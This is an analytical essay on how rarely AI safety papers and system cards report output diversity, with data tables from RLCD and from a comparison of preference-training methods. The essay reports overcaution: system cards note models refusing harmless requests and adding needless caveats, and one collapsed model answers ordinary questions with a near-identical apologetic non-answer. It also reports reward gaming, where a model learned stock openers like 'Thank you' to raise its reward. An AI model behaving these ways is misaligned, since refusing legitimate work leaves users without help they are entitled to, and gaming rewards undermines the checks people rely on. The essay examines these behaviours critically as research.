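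A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one chart plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than its predecessors and was less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats. The card also mentions that monitoring every external session in which the model uses tools has the drawback of requiring computing power.

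Over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, is also the drawback that stands out in Anthropic's reports. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers it, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious cyber requests more reliably in the coding tool Claude Code but also over-refuses more.

Two research papers report diversity scores. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained a model to be harmless and counted its repeated words. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student-workshop paper at the EACL language-technology conference, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on both safety and diversity.

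| Source | Costs and side effects reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Refusals of harmless requests, needless caveats, computing power for monitoring |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness, answer length, predictability of the text, distinct-n |
| Janiak and colleagues | Factual accuracy, conciseness, refusals of harmless requests, within-prompt diversity |

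The two papers are in the table because they report diversity, so they aren't a representative sample, and the table can't show how rare the practice is.

The evidence that safety papers seldom report diversity comes mostly from researchers' own statements. Janiak and colleagues write that no earlier study had systematically examined how particular alignment methods affect diversity along with safety and other goals. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, writes that how to make AI safe without widespread homogenization is understudied. Both are probably right, but their statements are limited evidence because researchers usually say that their subject has been neglected.

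A proper count would cover every paper on safety training from, say, one conference and record whether each reports within-prompt diversity, across-prompt diversity or neither. A handful of papers would be too few, because even if none of twelve randomly chosen papers reported diversity, the true share could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

### Repetitive refusals in RLCD

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, a method from Yang and colleagues, needs no human ratings. An unaligned model writes two replies to the same conversation, one with a note in the prompt asking for, for example, a harmless response and one with a note asking for a harmful response. The method automatically labels the first reply as better. The rest is ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, using these labelled pairs.

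They applied this to LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and trained separate models for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines. The harmlessness training started directly from the base model, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of safety training. It doesn't isolate that effect completely, because some of the notes also asked for helpful or honest replies.

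To measure diversity, they took 10,000 words of each model's output, using at most the first 20 words of any reply, and calculated distinct-n. The sample therefore contains at least 500 replies, and the score describes across-prompt diversity of wording. These are the results on the harmlessness prompts, many of which contain offensive or dangerous requests. The last column is how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's reply less harmful than the base model's:

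| Model | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.9% | 74.0% | 94.7% | – |
| RLCD, pairs written by LLaMA-7B | 11.0% | 42.5% | 66.4% | 82.8% |
| RLCD, pairs written by LLaMA-30B | 21.3% | 68.8% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

Training on pairs from the smaller model halved the share of different words, while training on pairs from the larger model hardly changed it. Yet the two trained models were about equally harmless, and human raters scored the second slightly higher against the base model (5.59 compared with 5.44, where 4.5 is a tie). Harmlessness therefore did not require a large loss of variety in this experiment. The cause of the difference is less clear, because Yang and colleagues searched for the best KL penalty strength and training length for each version, so the two models may differ in more than the source of their pairs.

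Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, which they describe as somewhat repetitive but often correct. This is a sensible reading, because a model can rightly decline fifty dangerous requests in the same words. But a rough calculation suggests that refusals don't explain the whole drop. If the other replies had stayed as varied as the base model's, at least 52% of all replies would have had to be refusals that added no new word to the sample. Yang and colleagues say only that the model sometimes refuses, so some of its other replies must have become more alike as well. One that they print is a vague offer to understand what the user is "hoping to explore". Recalculating distinct-n without the refusals would have shown whether they account for the whole drop.

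The replies also varied less in length. The standard deviation fell from 89.1 tokens to 28.8, while the average barely changed, from 67.5 to 66.5. Some of the drop in variation is an improvement, since the base model sometimes ran on until it hit the 300-token limit.

On the helpfulness prompts, distinct-1 rose from 26.2% to 30.2%, but those scores are for the separate model trained for helpfulness. They don't show how harmlessness training affects ordinary answers. Nobody scored the harmlessness model's diversity on ordinary requests, where a loss would matter most to users.

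### When the safest model says one thing

The same paper reports a more extreme case with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model judges which of two replies is better. Yang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter judge worked examples that dealt only with harmlessness, and the model trained on its judgements collapsed to a single stock reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologized, said it wasn't sure how to help and offered to ask some questions. It responded in nearly the same words to a request for insults and to someone who wanted to break into a shed.

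GPT-4 still preferred this model's replies over RLCD's for harmlessness, by 57.9% to 42.1%, but it preferred RLCD's for helpfulness, by 56.9% to 43.1%. An evaluation of harmlessness alone would have ranked the collapsed model first. The helpfulness score does show a problem, but the gap is modest for a model that says almost the same thing to everyone. Yang and colleagues noticed the collapse by reading the outputs, and they left this model out of their diversity tables.

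The researchers who designed RLCD, a safety method, met a milder version of the problem. When the notes in their prompts asked for politeness, the model soon learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. Partly for this reason, they removed many of those requests. They could easily have counted how often replies began with these phrases.

### Diversity beside safety in one comparison

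Janiak and colleagues also started from LLaMA-7B, but first gave it supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. From that checkpoint they trained four more models with different preference methods:

- DPO.
- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF.
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model.

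About half of the preference data concerned safety. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured within-prompt diversity on harmless instructions and summaries, which is the right place to look for unwanted side effects. The table averages their results at a temperature of 1.0 over three sets of harmful requests and four sets of harmless ones. EAD is the length-corrected version of distinct-n.

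| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Embedding distance | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56% | 1.6% | 0.282 | 0.770 |
| DPO | 5% | 1.7% | 0.264 | 0.781 |
| PPO | 8% | 2.5% | 0.279 | 0.770 |
| KTO | 22% | 1.2% | 0.240 | 0.784 |
| ORPO | 32% | 1.6% | 0.289 | 0.800 |

The safest models did not lose the most variety. DPO reduced harmful answers the most and lost 6% of the embedding distance, while KTO was much less safe and lost 15%. PPO was nearly as safe as DPO and lost about 1%. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but there is no sign here that a given gain in safety brings a fixed loss of variety.

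Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced diversity of meaning. This holds for DPO and KTO on all four sets of prompts, but PPO's embedding distance was slightly higher than the starting model's on two sets and lower on the other two. The paper gives confidence intervals only for the comparisons between answers, so PPO's small differences in diversity could be noise.

The combined scores are less reliable than the individual ones. Janiak and colleagues say their diversity score averages embedding distance, an entailment-based score and EAD, but the printed averages match embedding distance and EAD alone. For summaries at a temperature of 1.0, they match one minus that average, which reverses the order of the models. PPO therefore appears as the most varied of the five, with 0.416, although it has the lowest embedding distance and EAD.

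Averaging diversity scores can hide a loss even when the arithmetic is right. On the main set of instructions, DPO lowered embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, from 0.258 to 0.246, but raised EAD, which measures variety in wording, from 0.680 to 0.702. The average rose slightly, from 0.469 to 0.474, so a reader who saw only that number would conclude that DPO had not reduced diversity at all. Papers need to report scores for wording and meaning separately.

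The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, although Janiak and colleagues say that their design does. Unlike the starting model, each preference-trained model learned from both new general preferences and safety data. Training one more DPO model on the general preferences alone would separate the two effects. This small addition would have been more useful than any of the existing comparisons.

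Even this study's diversity results have gaps. Janiak and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which samples 16 answers and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. The summary table gives best-of-N the starting model's diversity scores, apparently unchanged, while the detailed table leaves its diversity cells empty. Measuring diversity across sixteen best-of-16 answers would have taken 256 samples per prompt. For a second model, Qwen2, the results list grammatical correctness instead of diversity.

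### Reasons for leaving diversity out

None of these researchers explains why other papers omit diversity. Any account of motives is therefore an inference, though several rest on documented facts.

Many safety evaluations score one answer at a time. Yang and colleagues, for example, had people compare single replies from two models on 200 prompts, and had GPT-4 do the same on 1,000. One answer per prompt is too few to measure diversity within a prompt, but it is enough to measure diversity across prompts, as Yang and colleagues did with distinct-n. Scoring single answers can therefore explain why a paper doesn't report a Vendi Score, but not why it doesn't report any measure of repetition.

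The cost of sampling more answers could discourage some researchers, but it is a weak explanation for why large developers seldom report diversity. OpenAI already tests Astra with repeated attacks and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts. In another test, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A diversity test with 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from two models would need only 6,400 answers, and even the EACL study, a workshop paper, used 16 samples per prompt.

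The greater obstacle is the need for a comparison model without safety training, which at a large company may never have existed. OpenAI describes alignment improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and says that it built protections for users under 18 into post-training. There is therefore no checkpoint at which Astra was finished except for safety. The lack of a comparison model seems the most convincing explanation for why system cards seldom report diversity, though this is an inference. It doesn't apply to papers that fine-tune an existing model on safety data, because the original model is available for comparison.

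Diversity has no agreed metric. Rios-Sialer argues that there can be no universal measure because people disagree about which similarities and differences are meaningful. A researcher who picks one score therefore has to defend it. But developers already report how often models refuse harmless requests, and that measure also depends on a judge. When Janiak and colleagues compared three language models as judges of refusals, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o agreed on about 99% of judgements, but GPT-4o-mini agreed with the other two only 45–55% of the time. Researchers could likewise report an imperfect score for diversity.

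The loss is also easy to overlook when a model has little variety to begin with. Safety training usually follows stages that may already have removed most of the variety, as fine-tuning had before DPO in Olmo 3's Think model. Any further loss may then look small, though it can still matter when so little variety is left. Janiak and colleagues similarly suggest that the differences they found are small because they trained their model only on instruction data. It is unknown whether anyone has left out a diversity score because the change looked small.

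Another reason is that developers often want consistency. Rios-Sialer describes alignment as developers trying to make behaviour uniform in the ways they consider safe. Someone who has taught a model to refuse reliably may see a drop in diversity as proof of success, which is correct for dangerous requests but not for harmless ones. Safe behaviour also doesn't require nearly identical answers. When Janiak and colleagues raised DPO's temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, its average embedding distance on harmless prompts almost tripled, from 0.093 to 0.264, while the share of harmful requests it answered went from 5.7% to 5.0%.

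Safety papers may also leave out diversity because reviewers don't ask about it. This is a guess, and the documents described here contain no evidence for it. It would be easy to check by counting, in the reviews that some conferences publish, how many reviewers of safety papers ask about refusals and how many ask about diversity.

### Homogenization as a safety problem

Rios-Sialer argues that lost diversity is one of the harms that safety research exists to prevent, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a side effect. In this account, training data underrepresents some groups and describes others through stereotypes. Models then amplify whatever is most common in the data, and people or ideas that were merely rare disappear from the output. Post-training narrows the output further. It suppresses dangerous behaviour, but may also make the model more uniform in unintended ways.

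Rios-Sialer gives three reasons to care about the rare cases that disappear. Unusual cases teach us things that typical ones don't, as outliers do in science. Rare events, such as edge cases for self-driving cars and odd patterns that reveal security flaws, can have large consequences. Finally, rare examples often come from groups that others have ignored or silenced, so losing them adds to an existing injustice.

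The paper's experiment prompts Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to write a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Some stories that began with a nurse and "his partner" even switched partway through to make the nurse the woman.

A general diversity score could miss some harms. For example, a hundred stories about nurses might have very different plots and settings, and so a high Vendi Score, while every nurse is a woman. Rios-Sialer proposes letting the people affected name the features that matter, such as the nurse's gender, and then measuring how the model's answers are distributed over those features. The drawback is that two studies' results are comparable only if they choose the same features.

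The experiment doesn't show that safety training causes the problem, because it tests one prompt on one aligned model without comparing it to the base model. Rios-Sialer attributes the narrowing mainly to the training data and says alignment partly counteracts what the model learned from it. Safety training could therefore make the nurse stories more varied, for example if it discourages stereotypes.

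The larger claims need more support. Rios-Sialer warns that if models offer too few perspectives, people may gradually lose the ability to imagine alternatives, which could weaken human influence over culture and knowledge. This is possible, and evidence that people's writing becomes somewhat more alike when they use models is consistent with the first step, but the later steps are speculation. The paper also compares the danger with social media, where recommendation algorithms contributed to polarization and in some cases to violence. But polarization makes groups more different from one another, and a model that gives everyone the same answer would tend to do the opposite. The comparison therefore supports a general warning about influential technology better than it supports a warning about sameness.

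Safety researchers have good reason to measure output diversity even if they have no interest in fiction or culture. They use language models to write test questions and attacks, and if a model keeps producing the same few attacks, the tests will miss others.

### When a diversity score is unnecessary

Not every safety paper needs to report diversity, because some interventions leave ordinary answers unchanged. A filter that blocks dangerous answers after they are written doesn't change how the model writes the rest, and neither does a monitor that alerts a person when an agent misbehaves. For these, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks already measures most of what users lose. A filter could still reduce diversity by blocking one type of harmless answer, such as crime fiction, more than others, but a breakdown of the blocked answers by topic would reveal that.

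A badly made measurement can be worse than none. A small study may find no significant difference because it had too few prompts, and readers may take this as proof that the method is harmless. A required score could also become a training target, and developers could raise distinct-n just by varying how the model's responses begin.

Diversity is most worth reporting when the intervention changes the model's weights and the model will answer open-ended requests. A paper on training a general chatbot to refuse more reliably meets both conditions, while one on a classifier for dangerous chemistry questions meets neither.

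### A model report

Suppose that researchers add safety data to the preference training of a chat model. For comparison, they train a second copy from the same checkpoint, with ordinary examples in place of the safety data. They choose 200 harmless prompts that have many good answers, such as requests for stories, names and advice, and sample 16 answers per prompt from each model at the same settings. All the numbers in this example are invented:

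| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean Vendi Score without safety data | 2.10 |
| Mean Vendi Score with safety data | 1.95 |
| Difference | −0.15 |
| 95% interval, from a bootstrap over prompts | −0.21 to −0.09 |
| Largest loss the researchers would tolerate, fixed beforehand | 0.10 |

The whole interval lies below zero, so the model trained with safety data is less varied on prompts like these. The researchers can't claim that the loss is within tolerance, because the whole interval would have to lie above −0.10 and it extends to −0.21. They also can't quite claim that the loss exceeds the tolerance, because the interval includes −0.09.

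More prompts would narrow the interval. If the difference stayed at −0.15, about 290 prompts would put the whole interval below −0.10. With only 20 prompts, the interval would have run from about −0.34 to +0.04, and a careless author could have reported that safety training had no significant effect on diversity, although the estimate was the same.

Researchers have to set the tolerated loss of diversity before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose a limit that the model passes. One way to justify the limit is to take sets of 16 answers, replace a few with paraphrases of others and ask people when they begin to miss the variety. The change in the Vendi Score at that point is a reasonable limit. A percentage change is a poor substitute because the score can't fall below 1. For example, a drop from 2.10 to 1.95 is 7% of the full score but 14% of the part above 1.

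Refusals can lower or raise a diversity score. If the safety-trained model refuses a harmless prompt all 16 times in similar words, the score for that prompt falls to about 1. Three such prompts out of 200 would account for about 0.02 of the difference between the models. But if 15 answers are identical and the last is an unrelated refusal, the Vendi Score is 1.26 instead of 1, so unreliable behaviour counts as variety. Researchers should report the refusal rate separately, along with a quality score, and calculate diversity from equal numbers of real answers by each model.

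The interval doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. Suppose the researchers repeat both runs twice with new random seeds and find differences of −0.02 and −0.22. Together with the original difference, these average −0.13, but a 95% interval based on the three pairs of runs would extend from about −0.38 to +0.12. The researchers would know that the first two models differ, but not whether the safety data caused the difference. When more runs are too expensive, the fair solution is to limit the claim to the models compared.

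With one pair of runs, the paper could report the result in two sentences: "On 200 open-ended harmless prompts, the model trained with safety data had a mean Vendi Score 0.15 lower than the model trained without it (95% interval 0.09 to 0.21 lower). We had set a tolerance of 0.10 and cannot claim the loss is within it."
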